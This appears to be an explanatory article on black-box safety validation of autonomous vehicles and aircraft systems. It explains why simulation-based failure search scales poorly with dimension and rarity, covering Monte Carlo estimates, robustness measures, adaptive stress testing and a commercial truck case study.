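# Why black-box failure search scales poorly in autonomous systems, and how decomposing the problem helps

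## What does it mean to search a black-box system for failures?

Safety validation means checking whether an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer, behaves safely in the conditions it will meet in use. Engineers do much of this in simulation. They run the system's software, vary things it does not control, such as sensor noise or other drivers' behaviour, and look for runs that end in failure. If they do this without using any knowledge of how the software works inside, they are testing it as a black box.

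Black-box testing works on almost any system, but the number of simulated runs it needs can grow very fast with the number of vehicles in a scene, the length of a run and the rarity of failure. One remedy is to split the search into smaller searches and combine the results. It helps to define the whole problem before splitting it, and much of the vocabulary for doing so comes from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021). Later work, such as *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), builds on the survey's notation.

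### A left turn in a simulator

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a small example that contains every part of the problem. A car at a T-junction has to turn left onto a two-lane road, where the other vehicles have the right of way. This car is the system under test, meaning the autonomous system whose safety is in question. Its simple software combines a standard car-following formula with rules that use the other vehicles' speeds and turn signals to judge whether the junction is clear.

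The state is the full description of the scene at one moment. It consists of each vehicle's lane, position along that lane, speed and whether its turn signal is on. The simulator advances the scene in steps of 0.18 seconds, and at each step another driver may do something unusual. A disturbance is any such change that the tester can make to the environment. The disturbance model is the probability distribution of disturbances in reality, and here it fits in a small table.

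| Disturbance to another vehicle | Change in acceleration | Probability per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.976 |
| Medium slowdown | −1.5 m/s² | 0.01 |
| Medium speed-up | +1.5 m/s² | 0.01 |
| Major slowdown | −3 m/s² | 0.001 |
| Major speed-up | +3 m/s² | 0.001 |
| Turn signal switches on or off | none | 0.001 |
| Driver's intention to turn changes | none | 0.001 |

These probabilities are guesses. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer write that the probabilities should come from real driving data and that, having none, they simply made larger disturbances rarer. Every later estimate of how likely a failure is therefore depends on these guesses. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial truck by adding error to its estimate of where the nearest vehicle is. They set the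 size of the error from a requirement on the sensors instead of from measurements, so a sensor that meets the requirement should do no worse than the simulated one. This assumes that smaller errors never do more harm than larger ones, which is plausible for position noise.

A trajectory is the alternating sequence of states and disturbances in one run, beginning with the starting state. If the simulator has no other source of chance, the starting state and the disturbances determine everything that happens, and the probability of a trajectory from a given start is the product of the probabilities of its disturbances. The failure set contains the states that count as failures, which here are those in which the turning car has hit another vehicle. In one failure from the experiment, the other driver accelerates early, when the turning car has already classified the gap as long enough, and the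 two collide about 1.8 seconds into the run.

Aviation problems have the same structure. A talk at the programming conference JuliaCon, *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), gave the example of two aircraft on a collision course and a controller that tries to keep them apart. The disturbances are observation errors, and an unlucky series of them can cause the controller to fail and the aircraft to collide.

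### Three tasks, each asking for more

For a run of ten steps with one other vehicle, we can simplify the real scene by assuming that exactly two disturbance sequences end in a collision. In the first, the other driver makes a major speed-up at the first step and then drives normally. In the second, the driver makes medium speed-ups at the first two steps and then drives normally. From the table, the first sequence has probability 0.001 × 0.976⁹, or about 0.00080, and the second has probability 0.01² × 0.976⁸, or about 0.00008.

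Falsification is the search for a disturbance sequence that makes the system violate its safety requirement. One such sequence is enough, and anyone who doubts the result can replay the run. According to *ARCH-COMP 2026* (Khandait et al., 2026), the tools that compete in the field's annual falsification contest typically stop when they have found one input that breaks the requirement.

The next task is to find the most likely failure. Here, only the single major speed-up is a correct answer. A tester who has found the pair of medium speed-ups has found a genuine failure, but can't tell from that run alone whether a likelier one exists. The task therefore needs a disturbance model, which falsification can do without, and a comparison with failures that the search may not have reached. The extra work is useful because, as Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer point out, nobody can build a car that avoids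 every possible accident, so a list of arbitrary accidents is of limited use to the people who have to fix the car. Adaptive stress testing, a family of methods that usually relies on reinforcement learning, is designed to find the most likely failure.

The failure probability is the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model ends in failure. In the example it is about 0.00089, the sum of both failure sequences' probabilities. A tester who overlooks either sequence underestimates it, and in a realistic scene the sum covers too many failures for anyone to see individually. Regulators and manufacturers care about this figure because it can serve as a criterion for acceptance and certification.

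*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) scores falsification by the share of runs that fail, most-likely-failure analysis by the likelihood of the likeliest failure found, and failure probability estimation by the quality of the estimate. The paper treats probability estimation as capturing all three tasks. This seems right as a rough ordering by how much one has to know, but it isn't a strict hierarchy, because someone could get a decent failure probability from enough ordinary runs without identifying the single most likely failure.

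### The failure distribution

One object ties the tasks together. The failure distribution is the distribution of trajectories given that they end in failure, and Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer write it in a form equivalent to

f(τ) = 1{τ ends in failure} · p(τ) / P(failure)

Here τ is a trajectory and p(τ) is its probability under the disturbance model. The term 1{…} is 1 if the trajectory ends in failure and 0 otherwise, so safe runs get zero probability. Dividing by the failure probability makes the probabilities of the failing runs add up to one while keeping their relative sizes. The resulting distribution gives the probability of each trajectory, given that the car crashed. In the ten-step example, the single major speed-up gets about 0.91, the two medium speed-ups get about 0.09, and everything else gets zero.

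Falsification amounts to finding any trajectory for which f is above zero. The most likely failure sits at the peak of f, and the failure probability is the denominator. This is also why nobody can write f down in advance for a system worth testing: the denominator is the very number the tester is after. (The same distribution would be the ideal one to sample from in importance sampling, a technique for estimating rare probabilities.)

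Real failure distributions tend to have more than one peak. The turning car might crash because an oncoming driver speeds up, or because a driver signals a turn and then goes straight on. These accidents have different remedies, and a search that settles on one may never find the other. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls this the "curse of multimodality". The study used a generative model to try to learn the whole distribution of observation errors that cause collisions when a car meets one other vehicle at a four-way intersection. Each round of training used the model's samples that came closest to a collision.

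### Robustness, or how near a run came to failing

To tell which run came closest to a collision, a tester needs a measure of robustness, which is how far a run stayed from violating the requirement. For the left turn, the obvious choice is the smallest distance between the turning car and any other vehicle during the run. If one disturbance sequence leaves 12 metres to spare and another leaves 0.8 metres, both runs are safe, but the second is the better place to look further, so the search can try small variations on it. If the simulator reported only "crash" or "no crash", these two runs would look the same, and a tester who had not yet found a crash would have no way to tell where to search next.

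For more complicated rules, testers write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, and calculate the robustness from the formula. An example in the Corso and colleagues survey forbids two aircraft from ever being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. With h and v for the two separations, the standard calculation gives

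robustness = smallest value over the run of max(h − 500, v − 100)

A large positive robustness value means the aircraft never came near a violation, a small positive value means they narrowly avoided one, and a negative value means they broke the rule. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) describes robustness geometrically, as how much one could perturb a run before it stopped meeting the requirement.

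The formula can also mislead the search. When the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, the robustness at that moment is 1,500, which comes entirely from the horizontal term. Reducing the vertical separation to 101 feet leaves the robustness unchanged, so it doesn't reflect the search's progress towards one of the two conditions for a violation. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large magnitudes can dominate the measure in this way, and that it can change abruptly, which makes it harder to optimise.

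Distance is also an imperfect measure of danger, since passing half a metre from a parked car is normal in traffic. Warner and colleagues guided one of their searches by minimum distance but also recorded the time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nothing changes. In 300 runs from that search, they counted nine collisions and a further ten near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

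Robustness also doesn't measure how likely a failure is. A search that minimises only robustness may well find a failure that requires every driver on the road to behave very implausibly. For the most-likely-failure task, testers therefore include the probability of the disturbances in the quantity they minimise, often by subtracting a multiple of that probability from the robustness.

### Why testers accept a black box

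Proving the system safe would be better than searching it for failures. Formal verification attempts this by modeling the system mathematically and establishing either that no disturbance can lead to a failure or that some particular one does. Because the method has to account for every possible execution, it often fails to scale to large problems. Elimelech and colleagues add that whether a system can ever reach an unsafe state is undecidable in general. In practice, such proofs cover fairly simple systems or systems under special restrictions.

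The problems in the yearly competition for verifying neural networks are much smaller than a full autonomous system. *VNN-COMP 2025 Report* (Kaulen et al., 2025) defines a problem as one network, one property and a time limit. Its example is a classifier of handwritten digits and a single input image, with a limit on how far the image may change. The truck planner that Warner and colleagues tested, by contrast, generates long paths, chooses among them by a hierarchy of rules, refines the choice with a numerical optimiser, and has safety overrides and separate modes for departure, highway and arrival. A proof about one network inside such a system would still not establish what happens when the network's output moves the truck, which changes what the sensors detect next.

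Road testing uses the real system in the real world, but Warner and colleagues judge it too dangerous and expensive to be comprehensive. Companies also keep suites of difficult simulated scenarios and rerun them after each software update, but these catch only the kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of. Corso (2021) argues in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* that neither road tests nor fixed scenarios scale to complex systems, and that either may miss unforeseen failures.

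Testers who use black-box search "trade formal guarantees for scalability", in the words of a Stanford AI Lab blog post. If a search finds no failures, that doesn't prove there are none. Warner and colleagues drew 2,000 runs of a cut-in manoeuvre directly from their disturbance model and saw no collisions, but guided searches of the same manoeuvre then found some.

The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both traditions, with falsification and failure probability estimation first and formal methods afterwards. A free PDF was available by July 2025, and MIT Press has announced the printed book for about 10 November 2026.

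### Degrees of access

"Black box" describes how the tester treats the system. Corso and colleagues apply the term when the system's inner model is unknown or too complex to reason about, so a company can have all of its own code and still test the system as a black box. White-box methods, such as formal verification, use a full description of the system. Grey-box methods use some knowledge of its structure, such as where perception ends and planning begins. The truck test is arguably on the border between black-box and grey-box testing. Warner and colleagues call the driving software a black box and did not modify it, but they had to know where a vehicle's perceived position enters the planner in order to add noise to that position.

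Testers also differ in how much access they have to the simulator. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) requires three functions: one that resets the simulation to a given starting state, one that advances it by a step and returns the probability of that step and whether a failure has occurred, and one that reports whether the run is over. In one aircraft study that the Stanford AI Lab post describes, the researchers had less access. They could not see the simulator's state and controlled events only by choosing the seed of its random number generator. This suits a company that wants to reveal nothing, but it rules out any method that picks the next disturbance based on where the vehicles are.

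Whatever access black-box testers have, they learn about the system by running it. One evaluation is normally one complete simulator run, from the starting state to a failure or the time limit, and testers usually count runs to measure how much work a search takes. This measure is slightly crude. Elimelech and colleagues count the total length of simulation instead, because their method re-simulates only the part of a run that a change affects. For the truck, the 2,000 uneventful runs took 26 hours and 14 minutes, or about 47 seconds each. That would cost about 31 dollars on the rented machine that Warner and colleagues used for their cost figures, at 1.20 dollars an hour. A million runs at the same pace would take the machine about a year and a half.

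## Why does the number of simulations grow so fast?

Even a million runs are too few for many purposes. The number needed grows with dimension, which is how many separate quantities the tester can vary in a run, and with rarity, which is how seldom an ordinary run ends in failure. Dimension and rarity hamper different kinds of testing, but they are easy to confuse because hard problems usually have both.

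### Counting the possible runs

In the left-turn example, the other driver has seven options at each step, including doing nothing unusual. Ten steps, or 1.8 seconds of driving, allow 7¹⁰ disturbance sequences, about 282 million. Twenty steps allow about 8 × 10¹⁶, and a second vehicle would square either number.

Many disturbances, such as the error in a vehicle's measured position, can take any value within some range. If the tester controls d variables at each of T steps, and the run always starts from the same state, then dT numbers specify the run, so it can be treated as a point in a space of dT dimensions. With two position errors, one along the road and one across it, the space has 100 dimensions for a run of 50 steps. A tester who tried only ten values of each variable at each step would have 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to run, which would take about 3 × 10⁸³ years at a billion simulations a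 second.

Failures tend to come in clusters, so nobody has to run every sequence. If one series of position errors causes a collision, a slightly different series probably does too. We only need enough tests to be sure of hitting every cluster above a certain size.

Scale every variable to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible runs fill a cube with sides of length 1 in D = dT dimensions. Suppose the failing runs fill a smaller cube around some unknown point and reach a distance r from that point along each axis. A test hits this region only if it lies within r of the point along every axis. The point could be anywhere, so every point in the large cube needs a test within r of it. One test can serve only the points in a cube of side 2r around itself, which has volume (2r)ᴰ. N tests therefore cover a volume of at most N(2r)ᴰ, and they have to cover a volume of 1, so

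N ≥ (1/2r)ᴰ

A regular grid achieves this minimum when 1/(2r) is a whole number. For r = 0.05, the grid needs 10 tests in one dimension, 100 in two and 10¹⁰⁰ in a hundred.

Intuitions about size are unreliable in high-dimensional spaces. In 100 dimensions, it takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ tests, or about 10³⁰, to be sure of hitting every possible failure region that spans half the range of each variable. A region that spans 90% of each range fills only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the space, or less than three parts in 100,000.

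Knowing that the system responds smoothly helps, but not enough. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) quotes the general result that finding the best value of a function with a bounded rate of change, to within an error ε, takes on the order of (1/ε)ᴰ evaluations on a grid. Robustness, measured for example as the smallest distance to another vehicle, may be such a function. If that distance changes by at most L metres per unit change in the disturbances, a run in which it is 12 metres rules out a collision for any disturbances within 12/L of the ones tested. Each safe run then rules out a larger region, which reduces the base of the power but doesn't change the exponent D, the number of dimensions searched.

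All of this is a worst case, in which the tester knows nothing about where the failures lie and wants to be certain of missing none. Suppose instead that a crash depends on only three of the 100 variables, perhaps the position errors just before the car commits to its turn. If the failure region covers a tenth of the range of each of those three and the full range of the other 97, about one in every 1,000 tests placed uniformly at random will hit it, even if the tester doesn't know which three matter. Splitting up a search can work only where the problem has structure like this.

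### How many runs an estimate needs

Plain Monte Carlo can estimate the failure probability without covering the space. The tester draws N runs from the disturbance model, counts the failures and divides by N. If the true failure probability is p, each run counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N, so the estimate has a standard deviation, or typical error, of √(p(1 − p)/N).

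An error of 0.001 is negligible if p is 0.3 and useless if p is one in a million, so the error has to be compared with p itself. Dividing by p gives

relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np))

When p is small, the relative error is close to 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. The times below assume one machine and the truck simulation's 47 seconds per run.

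| Failure probability | Runs for 10% relative error | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 9,900 | 5 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁶ | 1.5 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 150 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 150,000 years |

The runs are independent, so many machines can share them. A thousand machines would finish 10⁸ runs in about eight weeks, for around 1.6 million dollars at the rental price in the truck study. A large company could afford that once, but probably wouldn't want to repeat it after every software update. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the cost is a thousand times higher.

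These figures allow for one standard deviation of error. A margin that holds with 95% confidence requires 1.96², or 3.84, times as many runs. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, give a version of this formula but print 1.96 instead of 1.96². They state that a 1% margin on a probability of 0.001 requires 10 million runs. The corrected figure is about 38 million.

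The number of variables doesn't affect how many runs are needed, because the derivation uses only the fact that each run either fails or doesn't. Suppose a system has 100 variables, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and fails whenever their average exceeds one half. Half of all runs fail, and 100 runs give the failure probability to within 10%. If a system has only one such variable but fails only when it falls within an interval one millionth wide, the same accuracy requires 10⁸ runs. A crowded scene may take longer to simulate than an empty one, but it doesn't need more runs if the failure probability is the same.

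More runs also don't reduce errors in the simulation itself. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, separate the error of an estimated failure rate into three parts: the sampling error, the gap between the simulated system and the real one, and the gap between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. Only the sampling error shrinks as N grows. Liu and Feng point out that an error of 10⁻⁴ in the modelled probability of a driver's behaviour might be small for most uses but may be unacceptable when the event of interest has a probability of 10⁻⁶. In the left-turn example, the disturbance probabilities are guesses, so 10⁸ runs would estimate the failure rate very precisely, but only for a driver who behaves as guessed.

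### The same calculation on real roads

A tester who has seen no failures can still put an upper limit on p. The chance that N runs all end safely is (1 − p)ᴺ, and any value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5% is implausible. For the 2,000 safe runs of the truck's cut-in manoeuvre, the limit is about 0.0015, so the truck could still collide once in every 700 runs on average.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to road testing. It treated each mile as a trial and used American drivers' 2013 record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. At that rate, the chance of driving 275 million miles without a death is 5%. A fleet that drove that far without a death would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

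Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its rate to within 20%, and how far to show that its rate was 20% lower than the human rate.

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events on the way | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
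| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from the Monte Carlo formula. A 20% margin of error requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of pedestrians, the weather or the layout of the streets, although real traffic has far more dimensions than any simulator. Road testing also needs no disturbance model, because real disturbances occur on the road.

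In 2016 these distances seemed impractical to drive. Google's test fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

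CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of March 2026. Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed 275 million in July and would take more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

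The threshold of 275 million miles holds only if nobody has died. It rises to about 435 million miles after one death and about 578 million after two. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injury, and says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. It also advises against using a national average as the benchmark, since crash rates differ greatly from place to place. Nearly half of the miles that Waymo's cars now drive in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). These empty miles lower deaths per mile without making the driving any better, because there is no occupant who could be killed.

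Driverless cars have already covered enough miles to compare their injury crash rate with that of human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, but it has some outside support. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American insurers' research body, which found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

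An improvement this large would also reduce the distance needed to compare death rates. The 11 billion miles in the table are for a fleet that is only 20% better than human drivers. If a fleet's death rate were 80% below the benchmark, we would expect about 1.3 deaths in 578 million miles, with an 87% chance of no more than two, so that distance would probably be enough. Waymo would reach it around the start of 2028. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles for such a fleet, which can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, and *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others because this approximation is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism is fair here, but it has little effect on the headline figures, since the 275 million figure doesn't depend on the approximation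 and the figures in the billions assume dozens of deaths.

Waymo's miles also come from many software releases, pooled because each release alone has too few. The total is therefore evidence about the service over several years. A developer who wants to know whether this week's version is safe needs another method, and simulation is the obvious one.

### Do the two causes make each other worse?

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the main obstacle to safe driverless cars is the rarity of safety-critical events. These events occur so seldom that most of the available data contain almost no information about them. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer such events to learn from. The name "curse of rarity" echoes the "curse of dimensionality", the mathematician Richard Bellman's term for the kind of growth in the covering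 argument.

Their mathematical result concerns the training of neural networks. A network learns through a long series of small corrections, each averaged over a batch of data. Let Y be one component of the correction calculated from a single data point, and let p be the probability that the data point is safety-critical. Liu and Feng assume that the corrections from ordinary data average out to zero, and that the size of Y² has nothing to do with whether the data point is critical. They then compare Y with a version, Y_c, that replaces the contribution of all ordinary data with zero. Both have the same average, but

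Var(Y_c) = p·E[Y²] − E[Y]² ≤ p·(E[Y²] − E[Y]²) = p·Var(Y)

Training on everything therefore has at least 1/p times the variance of training on the critical data alone. If one data point in a million is critical, the factor is at least a million. Liu and Feng define rarity as −log₁₀ p, so they describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but this is the same growth in proportion to 1/p as in plain Monte Carlo. Here too, the proof does not depend on the number of dimensions. They acknowledge that they made both assumptions to simplify the theorem. The second is most plausible at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random.

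The terminology has shifted. In 2022, Liu and Feng called rarity "completely different" from dimensionality and argued that driverless cars are hard because the two compound. Their 2024 definition of the curse of rarity places the rare events "in high-dimensional variable spaces", which makes dimensionality part of the curse. In work with He and colleagues, Liu and Feng separate the two again, sorting problems by dimension and by probability. Go has many dimensions but no central rare event, an offshore platform has rare failures but is simple enough to calculate, and a driverless car has both difficulties. Because Liu and Feng took part, this isn't independent support for the idea.

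In plain Monte Carlo, rarity and dimension don't compound. Estimating a failure probability p of 10⁻⁶ takes 10⁸ runs whatever the dimension. Dimension can make failures rarer, though. Liu and Feng give the example of a car that misclassifies an object. An error in a single camera frame may do no harm, but errors in many frames in a row may cause a crash. If the chance of an error were one in 100 per frame, and the frames were independent, five errors in a row would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Real frames aren't independent, and whatever confused the classifier in one frame is probably still there in the next, so the true figure could be far higher. But p already includes the effect of dimension on rarity, so counting dimension separately would count it twice.

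The claim is much stronger for methods that try to improve on plain Monte Carlo. The 2022 version of Liu and Feng's argument covers two kinds of method. Deep learning handles many variables well, but it needs informative examples, and a learner rewarded only when the car crashes may go a million runs without a reward. Techniques designed for rare events, such as importance sampling, need far fewer runs in simple scenes, but their variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

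The two causes can multiply each other's effect. Suppose a tester wants to fit a bell-shaped distribution to the failing runs, so as to draw more runs like them. In two dimensions the fit has five unknown numbers: two averages, two spreads and a correlation. In 100 dimensions it has 5,150, and with fewer than 101 failing runs the fitted distribution always has no spread in at least one direction. Dimension determines how many failures the tester needs, rarity determines how many simulations it takes to find each one, and the number of simulations needed is the product. This product grows far more slowly with dimension than the covering number does, but it is still large. If one run in a million fails, collecting 101 failures by ordinary sampling takes about 10⁸ runs. Those runs already give the failure probability to within 10%, so the tester no longer needs the fit to estimate it.

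## Why do guided searches still struggle in large spaces?

The covering argument applies to a tester who chooses every test in advance. A guided search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one, so it rarely needs close to 10¹⁰⁰ tests. The number it needs depends on the shape of the problem as well as its size, and the main families of search have different weaknesses.

### Going downhill

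Optimisation methods treat the whole disturbance sequence as one list of numbers and try to minimise the robustness. Simulated annealing, one of many such methods surveyed by Corso and colleagues, changes the current list at random and simulates the result. If the robustness falls, the search continues from the new list. If it rises by Δ, the search still moves to the new list with probability exp(−βΔ), where β is a positive setting that controls how often this happens. Sometimes accepting a higher robustness lets the search escape from a local minimum that contains no failure.

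Each step takes one simulator run in any number of dimensions, but a random step becomes less useful as the dimension grows. If the robustness falls fastest in one direction, a random step of length 1 in D dimensions typically moves about 1/√D along that direction, forwards or backwards. That is 0.7 in two dimensions and 0.1 in a hundred. The tester could measure the slope instead, but a black-box simulator gives no derivatives, so this takes one run for each variable and one for the starting point. With 100 variables and the truck simulation's 47 seconds per run, measuring the slope once takes 79 minutes.

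A guided search can avoid exponential growth if it only has to move downhill, but the growth returns when the robustness function has many separate dips. If the function is a sum of 100 terms, each depending on a different variable and having two dips, it has 2¹⁰⁰ dips in total. Corso and colleagues consider the biggest drawback of optimisation to be that the space of whole disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run.

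A guided search has no direction to follow when small changes to the input leave the robustness unchanged. For example, one rule in the yearly falsification contest requires a car with an automatic transmission to stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after each shift into it. Gears are whole numbers, so a slightly different use of the throttle usually leaves the robustness exactly the same.

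### Predicting the result before running it

When each simulation takes a lot of computing time, a tester can fit a faster approximation, called a surrogate, to the results so far and search that first. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the robustness of an untested sequence from the tested ones near it and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. In each iteration, the search refits the model, picks a sequence with low predicted robustness or high uncertainty, and simulates it.

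In many dimensions, hardly any untested sequence is near a tested one. A common form of Gaussian process assumes that the robustness values at two points have a correlation of

exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the points and ℓ is the distance over which the system's response stays similar. If every variable runs from 0 to 1, the average of d² for two random points is D/6. With ℓ = 0.5, the correlation at that distance is 0.51 in two dimensions and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ in a hundred. A past run then says nothing about a typical new one, and the model can only predict the overall average. A larger ℓ would keep the points correlated, but it assumes a smoother system, and driving software that switches between braking and going may not be smooth at all.

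The computation also slows as runs accumulate, because the standard way to fit a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs. Ten times as many runs take a thousand times as long to fit. Corso and colleagues describe a remedy that keeps one coarse model of the whole space and fits separate models to the regions that look promising.

### Building a tree of disturbances

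Monte Carlo tree search builds the sequence one disturbance at a time. In each iteration, it follows a path of disturbances that have done well or that it has rarely tried, adds a new disturbance at the end, and completes the run, for example with random disturbances. It then credits the result to every choice along the path.

Guided searches struggle because the tree has so many branches. In the left-turn example, the other driver has seven options per step. If each run adds one new branch, a million runs can try every combination of options for the first seven steps, which is 1.26 seconds of driving. With a second driver, there are 49 options per step, and a million runs cover only the first three steps, or 0.54 seconds. The search can go much deeper along promising paths instead of filling the tree evenly, but only if early results show which paths are promising.

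Faster computing is only a limited help. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran five simulators at once and completed 2.7 to 5 times as many runs in the same time. Even five times as many runs would extend a full search tree with seven choices at each step by less than one step.

Another option is to make fewer choices. Las Vegas tree search, also in the Corso survey, can hold a disturbance for several steps and favours extreme values over moderate ones. If the other driver in the left-turn example could change behaviour only every five steps, a ten-step run would have 49 possible sequences instead of 282 million, but the tester would miss any failure that needs a quicker change.

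### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing treats the search for the most likely failure as a problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to find the likeliest ways for a prototype collision-avoidance system to let two aircraft come dangerously close. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* describes, the learning program, or solver, works in a loop:

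1. The solver resets the simulator to a starting state.
2. It chooses a disturbance, such as a sudden acceleration by another driver.
3. The simulator applies the disturbance and lets the system under test respond.
4. The simulator returns the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
5. The solver receives a reward and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the run fails or reaches its time limit. It uses the rewards to improve its choices, then starts another run.

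The reward at each ordinary step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. A run that ends in failure gets no further reward, and a run that reaches the time limit safely gets a large penalty. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most likely failing run.

The ten-step left turn shows why the penalty has to be large. The single major speed-up, which causes a crash, has a total reward of ln 0.001 + 9 ln 0.976, or about −7.1. The pair of medium speed-ups, which also causes a crash, has a total of −9.4. A run in which the other driver does nothing unusual has a total of −0.24 minus the penalty. If the penalty were 5, this safe run would total −5.24, higher than either crash, so the solver would learn to make the other driver behave normally. Any penalty above about 6.9 makes the likelier crash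 the best answer. In a real problem nobody knows that threshold beforehand, because it depends on the probability of the failure the search is meant to find.

The solver can be a tree search or a policy, which here is a neural network that takes in the current state and outputs a disturbance. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reported that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than Monte Carlo tree search, and did so more efficiently. One reason to expect this is that the same network chooses the disturbance at every step, so a longer run doesn't require a longer list of separate decisions. A policy can also apply what it learned in one state to similar states. The drawback is the number of runs needed for training, and Corso and colleagues warn that training can be complicated and brittle.

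In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed that the method also often found the same types of failure repeatedly, including many that no driver could have avoided. They found a wider range of failures after adding knowledge about driving to the reward.

### A commercial truck

Most tests of these methods used simple driving software. Warner and colleagues found that under ordinary random noise, a standard car-following model collided in 40.1% of runs, while a commercial truck planner had no collisions. A search can therefore succeed on the simple model without finding a rare failure.

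The July 2026 study used a cut-in manoeuvre, in which another vehicle moves into the truck's lane. The noise added to that vehicle's perceived position follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the curve widens with distance. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation is 2 metres along the road and a little over 0.2 metres sideways.

Warner and colleagues compared plain Monte Carlo with two guided searches. The first, adaptive stress testing, used a neural-network policy. Its penalty for a safe run grew with the smallest distance between the truck and the other vehicle, so the solver could learn from safe runs before its first collision. The second, diffusion-based failure sampling, used a diffusion model, which is a neural network that turns random numbers into realistic samples by removing noise in small steps. Here, the samples were sequences of position errors. After each round,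 the method kept the 30% of sequences that brought the vehicles closest together and retrained the model on them. Both guided searches trained for 1,000 runs before the evaluation below.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability | Average squared impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | 165 |
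| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | 115 |

Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions than the diffusion method, at about 2 cents of computing each instead of 52. But its collisions all followed much the same pattern, while the diffusion method's were more varied. Adaptive stress testing is designed to find the most likely failure, yet its collisions were also much less likely than the diffusion method's. Taken literally, the gap of about 1,380 in log-probability is a factor of 10⁵⁹⁹. The true gap is hard to state because log-probability is summed only up to the collision and so depends on how long each run lasted, but the diffusion method's failures were clearly more likely.

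The noise patterns suggest that the policy found a reliable way to cause a crash, but one much less likely than the likeliest. A collision required errors to the left, but the policy first added errors to the right, which Warner and colleagues judged unnecessary. Because the noise is centred on zero, every unnecessary error makes the run less likely.

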